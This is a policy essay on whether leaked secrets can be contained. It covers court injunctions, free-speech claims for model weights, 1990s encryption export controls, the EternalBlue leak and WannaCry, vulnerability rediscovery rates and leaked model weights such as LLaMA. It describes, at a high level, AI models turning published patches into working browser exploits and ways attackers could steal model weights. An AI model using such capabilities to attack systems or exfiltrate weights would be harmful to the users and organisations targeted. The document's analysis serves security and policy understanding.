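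In October 1988 the House of Lords refused to make the Spycatcher injunctions permanent. The duty of confidence protects information only while it is confidential, and by then people abroad had bought hundreds of thousands of copies of the book. Further publication in Britain would do little extra harm to national security. But the Lords ordered the Sunday Times to hand over its profits from an extract, because the paper had printed it just before the American edition appeared.

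The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in 1991. Its judges voted fourteen to ten to accept the injunctions up to 30 July 1987, but held unanimously that keeping them after that date had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression, because the book was no longer secret.

An American court reached a similar result in a case about software. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption system, sued Andrew Bunner and others who had put copies on their websites, arguing that the program contained its trade secrets. In January 2000 a California judge ordered them to take the program down.

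In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court lifted the order because the program had already spread so widely when the first judge acted that the association could not show it probably still had a secret to protect. The court added that posting a trade secret online doesn't always destroy it, since the posting may be too obscure or too brief for the people who matter to learn of it. A company that finds its leaked weights on a little-known site within an hour of their posting might therefore keep its legal claim.

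The DeCSS cases also show that the outcome can depend on which law the claimant uses. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* over the same program in New York, under a federal law that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. The defendants argued that an order would be pointless because so many copies were already online. Judge Lewis Kaplan replied in 2000 that accepting this argument would reward people for spreading the program. He ordered the magazine to stop posting it or linking to it, and an appeal court agreed in 2001. The trade-secret case ended differently mainly because trade-secret law protects secrecy, while the federal law bans the tool whether or not it is secret.

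An injunction may also remain useful after a fact becomes public if the harm goes beyond people knowing it. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), a married entertainer, whom the court called PJS, wanted to stop the Sun on Sunday from reporting his extramarital sex life. An American magazine named him while an English injunction was in force, and the story soon spread online. The Court of Appeal found that the injunction no longer served a purpose. The UK Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to one and kept it in place until trial.

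The majority accepted that PJS might have struggled if he had relied on secrecy alone. But privacy law also protects people from intrusion, and coverage across the English press would distress him and his young children far more than a story that readers had to look for. Lord Toulson dissented because he thought the story was already too widely known to be confidential in any meaningful way.

The reasoning in *PJS* is of limited use for dangerous software. An order against English newspapers prevents harm even if Americans can read the private story, because each paper that repeats it adds to the hurt. But an attacker needs only one copy of a program, so an order that leaves copies abroad would deter casual users at most. If an AI model leaked, trade-secret claims would probably weaken as the file spread, though the owner could still sue the person who took it. A ban based on what a model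 can do would still apply after publication, as the ban on DVD-unlocking tools did.

### Are model weights protected speech?

American lawmakers who wanted to impose such a ban, or to require a licence before publication, would also have to consider the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment protects AI model weights.

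Those who think the First Amendment protects publishing model weights often start with computer code. Federal appeals judges accepted in encryption cases such as *Bernstein* that source code can be speech. Weights are also the result of research, and publishing them lets other scientists examine, criticise and build on that research. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court described creating and sharing information as speech, even though the information in that case was commercial data on which drugs doctors prescribed. People also use language models to write and learn. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects what AI models produce, partly because users have a right to receive information. If they are right, a ban on publishing weights could restrict what users may read.

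The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed in 2024, arguing that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Programmers write source code partly for each other to read, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and learn what its developer thinks. Weights are mainly for a computer to run, much like a compiled program, and the government can regulate what a machine does without objecting to anyone's ideas. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but they need special tools, and most people who download a model only want to use it.

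Judges have been slow to extend free-speech protection. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined at an early stage of a lawsuit to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech. The February 2026 ruling against Defense Distributed is closer to the question of model weights, although it concerned gun files. It protects code only where using the code involves expressing or communicating ideas.

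A language model might do better under that test than a pistol design, because its output is text that people read. The government could reply that the text doesn't express the developer's ideas. It would be harder to argue for protecting a model that designs proteins, or one built to break into computers, even though its weights are the same kind of file. If other courts adopt the test, the answer could differ from model to model. If the Supreme Court takes up Defense Distributed's appeal, its decision on gun files might also settle part of the argument about weights.

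Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them. When a law targets what code does rather than the ideas it expresses, American courts usually ask whether the law serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The appeal court in the *2600* case treated DeCSS as speech and still upheld the order. National security is an important interest, but the government would also have to show that its restriction does some good. A publisher could use foreign availability as a constitutional defence by pointing to an equally capable model that anyone can download from China. Judge Kaplan's answer about rewarding people who spread a program would be weaker against this defence, because an American developer has no control over what a Chinese company publishes. The publisher would not have this defence for a model well ahead of anything already public.

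## What happened when the United States tried to keep strong encryption at home?

In the 1990s the United States tried to stop encryption software from leaving the country after Americans had already published it. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The State Department listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and body armour, and Americans needed a licence to export it. Officials worried that foreign governments, terrorists and drug dealers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

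By then universities in many countries were doing research on encryption. In early 1987, at the Army's request, the US Patent Office put a secrecy order on a patent application from three researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Their invention used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove they know a secret without revealing it. The order forbade the researchers to disclose work they had already presented abroad. The government soon withdrew the order.

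### PGP and the printed source code

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that lets people encrypt email without first meeting to exchange keys. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, wrote that he was trying to release it before the Senate could pass a bill containing a resolution that makers of communication systems should give the government a way to read the traffic. In June 1991, before the resolution failed, somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a network of discussion groups with readers around the world.

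Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. He maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). During the investigation, PGP became the most widely used email encryption program in the world, by his account partly because the case made it famous. Programmers in other countries rewrote it so thoroughly that little of his code remained. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes one of them warning that the law had not changed. No court ruled on whether posting PGP had been an illegal export.

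Zimmermann had meanwhile found a lawful way to export PGP. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into object code that a computer can run. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. By that October the State Department had not answered the publisher's request for clearance, but foreign bookshops were selling the book anyway. In *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995), Hortmann, a mathematician in Bremen, described rebuilding the program from the printed pages.

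Zimmermann's company repeated this in 1997 with version 5, which filled twelve volumes and 6,000 pages. In *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020), Gene Hoffman recalls preparing a courier box of the volumes and handing it to an activist, who sent it abroad. According to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), more than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages. If that is the group's total, it comes to about ten minutes a page.

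The book came out in mid-June and the volunteers posted the finished program in August, so the export rules delayed them by about two months. Other people didn't have to wait as long. While the scanning was still going on, the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* noted that a copy from MIT's American-only website was already on a Dutch server, presumably illegally. According to Hoffman, the Commerce Department questioned the company about the book, but concluded about two weeks later that selling a book was legal.

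### What the courts decided

Philip Karn, a network engineer, challenged the distinction between paper and disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong encryption methods. The Department said yes. In March he asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the Department ruled that the disk was a munition.

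Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the munitions list. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code, but upheld the rule because it was aimed at what the software did, not at any idea it expressed. He also found it rational to treat the disk differently from the printed code, since Karn admitted that the printed code took more time and effort to use.

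Karn had also argued that the code was already widely available abroad. Richey refused to consider this, because weighing the harm to national security was the President's job. He added that without the rule, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from, even if they already had some. Courts could reject the same argument about AI weights for the same reasons.

In *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (January 1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent Karn's case back because control over civilian encryption had moved to the Commerce Department. The court expressly left the constitutional questions open. Commerce also refused to let him export the disk. The case ended without a ruling after new regulations in January 2000 allowed the export of public source code. Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that, for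 practical purposes, he had got everything he wanted.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, whose output nobody can reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turns any such function into an encryption method. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, an English description of it and even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

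Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then against Commerce's. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed, by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the government could not make scientists get a licence before publishing under rules that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline for the President, and let no court review a refusal.

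The holding was narrow. The judges said that much software is not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, which is closer to model weights than source code is. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the judges did not have to rule on that argument. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want others to use it and very few want to discuss it.

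The decision lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). The new regulations came before the rehearing, so the case went back to Judge Patel. McCullagh (2003) reported that she dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the parts of the rules still in dispute.

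Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form if it included controlled software. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

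The judges in Junger's case accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government has to prove that the harm is real and that its rule will "in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way". Under that test, copies abroad matter much more than they did in Richey's ruling. But the court sent the case back for the district judge to consider the new regulations, without applying the test to encryption. Junger later argued that his case became the leading precedent because the Bernstein opinion no longer stood, according to LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

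By 2000, one appeals court ruling that source code is protected speech was in force, but no appeals court had finally decided whether the government could still control the code's export. The Supreme Court heard none of the three cases.

### From munition to ordinary export

The government did most of the loosening itself. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. At first the move changed less than it seemed to, because Commerce excluded encryption from the exemptions for published items and for items already available abroad. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach still counted as an export.

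Over the next three years the U.S. Department of Commerce let companies sell stronger encryption abroad. Its January 2000 rules let people export public source code and let companies sell consumer products with strong encryption abroad after a government review. In 2006 the department still required a one-time technical review of most encryption products, and licences for some sales to foreign governments.

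The lawsuits probably contributed, but American companies were also losing customers. In 1998 an advisory committee to the President found that for many kinds of software, business buyers refused products without encryption. Online shopping and banking needed it too, so the government had its own reason to want strong encryption widely used.

### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the controls said that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, and two surveys tried to measure how much was available. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a survey begun in 1993, using trade magazines, buyers' guides, web searches, and requests for information in newsgroups and mailing lists. It found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier.

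At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used strong encryption methods with longer keys than DES, the ageing American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. The survey listed the products in an appendix, though, so anyone could check the count.

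*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when American and British officials were considering mandatory "backdoors", which would let police read encrypted data. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter helped to produce a first list of about 600 products, and the researchers added others from Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted 865 products from 55 countries, including 304 from the United States, 546 from elsewhere and 15 they could not place.

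The comparable counts of foreign products are therefore 805 in the earlier survey and 546 in the later one. The drop does not mean that the foreign supply shrank, because both surveys were incomplete and few products appear in both. Schneier and colleagues judged quality mainly from marketing material and found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products.

They also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that export controls did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of products cannot establish that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The surveys are better evidence that a buyer who wanted strong encryption could find it outside the United States. The surveys also don't record how many people used each product, and the most popular products were American.

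### What the controls achieved

Most people used whatever encryption came with their software. American companies made the leading web browsers, and until US export rules loosened, they generally had to sell foreigners a weaker version. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

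Customers abroad could replace the weak encryption in exported browsers, but only if they knew it was weak and cared enough to do so. An Australian programmer gave away Fortify, a small program that restored full-strength encryption in exported copies of Netscape. Brokat, a German company, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to the President's advisory committee.

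The U.S. Department of Commerce had argued that controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. This argument was reasonable for ordinary users. An intelligence agency that intercepts messages in bulk benefits when most people have weak encryption, even if its most careful targets have PGP. The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by several years, although they did little to slow the spread of knowledge about how it works.

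The United States has kept secret how much intelligence it gained from this, so outsiders cannot say whether it was worth the lost sales and weaker security. Some of the delay would have happened without the rules. Most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than a decade after they changed in 2000, because many website owners did not think encryption was worth the cost and trouble.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

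Web servers had to work with the exported browsers, so programmers built the weak "export-grade" encryption into the common software for secure connections. Many servers still supported it in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit it.

The first flaw, FREAK, concerns RSA, an encryption method that can be broken by factoring its key into primes. The old rules limited exported RSA keys to 512 bits. When a browser and a server start a secure connection, they first agree on an encryption method. An attacker between them could change the browser's request into one for an export-grade key, and because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the weak key they had not requested. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. In 1999, a research team needed months to factor a 512-bit RSA number, but by 2015 anyone could do it in several hours with about $100 of rented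 computing. Many servers also kept using the same weak key for a long time, so one factorisation could open many connections.

Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so browsers without the FREAK bug were also vulnerable. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, and after a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. They estimated that they could attack about 7% of the million most popular websites this way.

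The government meant the rules to leave foreigners with encryption that American agencies could break but most other people could not. As computers got cheaper, other people could break it too. Fifteen years after the government gave up the policy, it was still putting people at risk, including Americans with up-to-date browsers.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI models and encryption programs are both files that people can copy freely. Both can also be developed abroad. Israeli researchers, German companies and volunteers in Norway did not need American permission to work on encryption, and Moonshot AI did not need it to publish Kimi K3. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, an analysis prompted by the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Sherman (2026) observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on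 physical goods.

But encryption software took few resources to write. Zimmermann wrote PGP without funding, and a competent programmer abroad could have written something similar from published papers. Training a frontier model takes a large company, many chips and a lot of electricity, so a government has far more to control before the weights exist. Most readers of a published paper on how to train such a model could not train one themselves.

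Encryption also ran on any home computer, so states could not limit the use of PGP by controlling the chip supply, as they can with K3. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers are much more like encryption in this respect.

Encryption also reached a point where most users needed nothing better. Someone with a good copy of PGP in 1997 gained little from a stronger cipher in 1998, so one leak or one book of source code could defeat the control more or less permanently. AI models are still improving quickly, so the next one may be worth controlling even if an earlier one has leaked.

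The greatest difference between encryption and AI is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while some AI models can help users attack others directly. Encryption harms others mostly by helping criminals and spies hide. Because it protects its users, the weak export versions left many ordinary people less secure. Withholding a dangerous AI ability could make ordinary people safer, but it could also leave them worse off if defenders needed the same ability.

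The controls on encryption worked best on people who made no effort to avoid them. That was useful for bulk surveillance, but most worries about AI misuse concern a few people with a strong reason to get around a restriction, and in the 1990s such people had PGP. An AI control that worked the same way would do more to slow a foreign economy's everyday use of American models than to stop a determined attacker. Even this slowdown would depend on foreigners having no good alternative, and under the encryption controls German banks were able to switch to Brokat.

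## What happens when secret software or model weights leak?

Zimmermann wanted people to copy PGP, but intelligence agencies and AI companies hold software they want to keep secret, and some of it gets out anyway. A thief may publish it or quietly keep it. Someone may also work out the secret independently, in which case better protection against theft would not have helped.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) made it to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch to correct the flaw on 14 March 2017.

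A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing samples of the agency's tools in August 2016 and offered the rest to the highest bidder. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the EU's institutions, dates the group's main release, which included EternalBlue, to 14 April 2017.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. Europol soon counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

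NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their tax software, then spread to multinational firms. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total at about $10 billion. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each of the two attacks in the billions.

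These figures are rough, and the leak wasn't responsible for all of the damage. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to get into computers that had the patch.

Nobody could recall EternalBlue after it leaked in April 2017, but Microsoft had released a patch in March for the flaw it exploited. The tool did not work on a patched computer, however many copies were in circulation. It caused so much harm because many organisations had still not installed the patch two or three months after its release.

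### Using a secret tool can reveal it

At least one other group had some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the American security company Symantec, covers a hacking group of the same name that CERT-EU describes as Chinese. On 31 March 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

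Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the program. It thinks the group most likely observed an NSA attack, captured the network traffic and built its own version from that. Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one, and the group never used the NSA's program for managing these tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Symantec thinks it less likely that Buckeye broke into a badly secured server or that an insider passed on the tools. Symantec is more confident in its press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, than in its report. In the release, it calls this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools from an attack on itself and using them against others.

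If that is right, an agency risks giving away a hacking tool every time it uses one. The developer of a hosted AI model faces less of this risk, because using the model does not reveal its weights. Rivals can train an imitation of the model on its answers (distillation), but this does not give them the weights.

Theft without publication also did less visible harm. Symantec found Buckeye's exploit tool in only five places between March 2016 and August 2017, and thought the group was probably after information. Other victims may have gone unnoticed, but WannaCry spread to 150 countries.

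### iPhone exploit kits in 2026

In 2026, two kits for breaking into iPhones, Coruna and DarkSword, reached ordinary criminals. A suspected Russia-aligned group had been using DarkSword against Ukrainians since at least late 2025, according to *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026). Attackers planted it on Ukrainian news and government websites that their targets were likely to visit. Google first described DarkSword publicly in March 2026 (Lake, 2026, *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report*).

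By May, criminals were spreading the kits through online advertisements. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation between 12 May and 17 November. It targeted people in over 47 countries, mainly to steal passwords, messages and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. It could steal these from anyone who opened one of its pages on an iPhone running a vulnerable version of iOS. Roshan and Stein call the kits "nation-state-grade", which describes their quality but doesn't establish who built them.

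*Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 75% of the iPhone spyware infections detected by the security company iVerify came from criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest from commercial spyware. iVerify detected 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers and 0.7 per 1,000 at companies, and it attributes the difference partly to companies forcing employees to install updates. People who already suspect a problem are probably more likely to scan their phones, so the true rate among all iPhone owners may be lower. iVerify also sells protection against such attacks.

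### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Secret flaws also become known without a leak when someone else finds them independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unreported for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. An agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves every user of the software exposed and is betting that no one else will find it soon.

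Two studies from 2017 give very different rates at which outsiders find secret software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that have no public fix. A private group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile. The rate was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full fourteen years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

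The other estimate, often given as 15 to 20% a year, was too high. That range comes from the original abstract, which Schneier on Security posted in July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in the bug database for Google's Chrome browser. Google's automatic testing software had generated many of the duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim about what their rates implied for the NSA's stockpile.

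The corrected study, *Taking Stock* by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them of high or critical severity. At least two independent parties had reported 340 of them, so the rediscovery rate is

340 / 2,679 = 12.7%

The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records were incomplete and did not list both of Heartbleed's discoverers.

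Even the corrected rate is about twice RAND's, mainly because the studies counted different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that two people reported to the software's maker, while Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that one group had kept for its own use and outsiders later made public. People who report flaws often find them with fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program junk data until it crashes, and two people who fuzz the same program can easily hit the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods.

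Both studies also have gaps. Herr and colleagues could count only rediscoveries reported before the patch. People have little reason to report a flaw afterwards, and criminals don't report flaws at all, so the study's rate is too low. RAND had usable dates for only about 127 flaws, and outsiders cannot check its data. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average life of an exploit closer to one year than seven.

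RAND's sample is much smaller than Harvard's but probably more like an agency's stockpile. The disagreement between the two rates matters most for a single flaw, because small chances add up over a whole stockpile. If an agency holds 50 flaws and others find each one independently, the chance that somebody finds at least one within a year is about 95% at RAND's rate and 99.9% at the corrected Harvard rate. At either rate, the agency should expect others to find some of its flaws every year, even if nothing is stolen.

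### What AI-assisted search has changed

Both estimates date from when people searched for flaws with much weaker tools. In April 2026, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and better techniques for using them.

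Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that defenders with access to Anthropic's model found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The Chinese company Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Rediscovery has probably become more common as a result. Herr and colleagues had already pointed out that malicious people are more likely to use a search tool too when it is widely available. Two strangers who run the same AI model on the same code may well find some of the same flaws. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that a person who finds a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. None of these counts gives a new rediscovery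 rate, though, because they don't show how often different searchers found the same flaw.

This makes secret flaws less valuable for agencies to hoard. The effect on users depends on who finds a flaw first, because a defender will get it patched, while an attacker may exploit it undetected for years.

### From a published fix to a working attack

A patch also reveals the flaw it repairs, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Experts used to need some time to build an exploit this way. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built them from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

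Mythos Preview was closed to the public. Z.ai at first allowed only selected security partners to use GLM 5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the model with open weights in August 2026, and Epoch AI tested it in October.

The Epoch AI study, summarised in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), was about the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes the corrected source code before it ships the new version of Firefox. To make security fixes harder to recognise, Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*).

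The researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. It had to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

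The $1,000 figure excludes most of what the researchers spent. Preparation and testing brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000, although an attacker would not have to repeat all of that spending for each version. The six successes were also not fully independent, because the attacks on the latest versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

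Even with these limits, the study shows that users can be exposed before they have a patch to install. Most of WannaCry's victims could have avoided the attack by installing a patch that had been available for 59 days. Firefox users in September could not install the fix because Mozilla had not yet shipped it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is difficult for open-source projects that work in public.

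### LLaMA and other leaked models

A patch can make a leaked exploit useless, but not a leaked AI model. Even if people fix some of the flaws that the model might help an attacker find, the attacker can use it to look for others. The model becomes less valuable mainly when better models are available.

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a BitTorrent download of all four models.

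Other programmers quickly built on the models. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest one on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. At the end of the month, researchers from American and other universities released Vicuna, which they had trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Universities could get LLaMA legitimately, so the leak does not explain all of this work, but it let people without Meta's approval run and modify the models too.

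Meta tried to limit the spread. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did. On 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded LLaMA from another site, and GitHub removed the program the next day. The removals made the weights harder to find on the main sites, but the BitTorrent copies remained available. In July, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

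The LLaMA leak is limited evidence about what a more dangerous leak would do. The largest LLaMA model was much less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven days after the leak.

Leaks have also come from break-ins and from customers. In October 2022, intruders stole the source code and weights of NovelAI's image generator, and hobbyists built many other models from the files. In January 2024, a compressed model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. He did not demand its removal, but jokingly suggested that whoever posted it might credit Mistral.

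### How well do companies protect their weights?

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
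| 4 | A leading state in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, exploiting unknown software flaws and getting physical access to the machines. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring attackers to test the defences. The highest level of security it described would take years to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies.

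Companies describe their security in general terms, and outsiders can rarely check it. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model. These were meant to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. That description roughly matches RAND's third level. A state that got past these protections would probably keep the weights to itself, as Buckeye kept its tools, so the public might never learn of the theft.

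One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so larger models take longer to steal. At a limit of one megabit a second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3's would take about 144 days, which would give the company a good chance of noticing. The smallest compressed version would still take 55 days. But the limit doesn't help if someone carries out a disk, or if an intruder finds a connection it doesn't cover.

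RAND's budgets also date from 2024, when attackers had to hire experts for work that AI can now do. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox each cost about $1,000, which is RAND's budget for an amateur. Breaking into a browser is much easier than stealing weights from a guarded network, so this does not mean an amateur could steal a frontier model. But a company that planned its defences around those budgets may now be at a lower security level than it thinks.

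## Why has published weapons science been harder to use than published software?

The people who made WannaCry copied the NSA's EternalBlue code into their own program, and it worked. They did not have to work out how the code exploited Windows. Scientists and journalists have also published information about hydrogen bombs and dangerous viruses, sometimes after a government tried to stop them, but very few readers have made a weapon from it.

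### Two failed attempts at secrecy

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, was about to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland thought secrecy about nuclear weapons was preventing public debate. He had no security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, but in six months he had pieced together the main ideas from published sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews.

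The government asked a court to stop him. The Atomic Energy Act treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document.

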